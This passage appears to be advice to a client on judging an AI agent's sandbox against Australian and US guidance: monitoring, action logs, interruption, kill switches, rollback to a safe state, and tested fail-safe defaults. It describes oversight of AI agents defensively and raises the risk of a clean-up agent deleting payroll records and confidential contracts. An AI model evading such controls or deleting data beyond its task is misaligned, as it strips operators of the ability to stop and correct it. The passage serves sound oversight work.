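In July, the Australian Signals Directorate called for monitoring throughout a task, with logs of actions and outcomes and a way to interrupt the agent. The Digital Transformation Agency, in its standard for Australian government agencies, asks for kill switches and a way to restore the last known safe state, which the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy doesn't score.

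Much of this advice recommends a practice without giving a result that would show it works. A company could say it has fail-safe defaults without ever switching off its policy service to test them. According to TechRadar, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST is also too general to grade a particular sandbox, because it deals with how organisations manage risk. The client should therefore ask the company for test results as well as a list of the guidance it follows.

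The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A task that lets an agent delete payroll records and confidential contracts doesn't fit that description. The client could reasonably ask the company to move its contracts to a drive that the clean-up agent can't reach.
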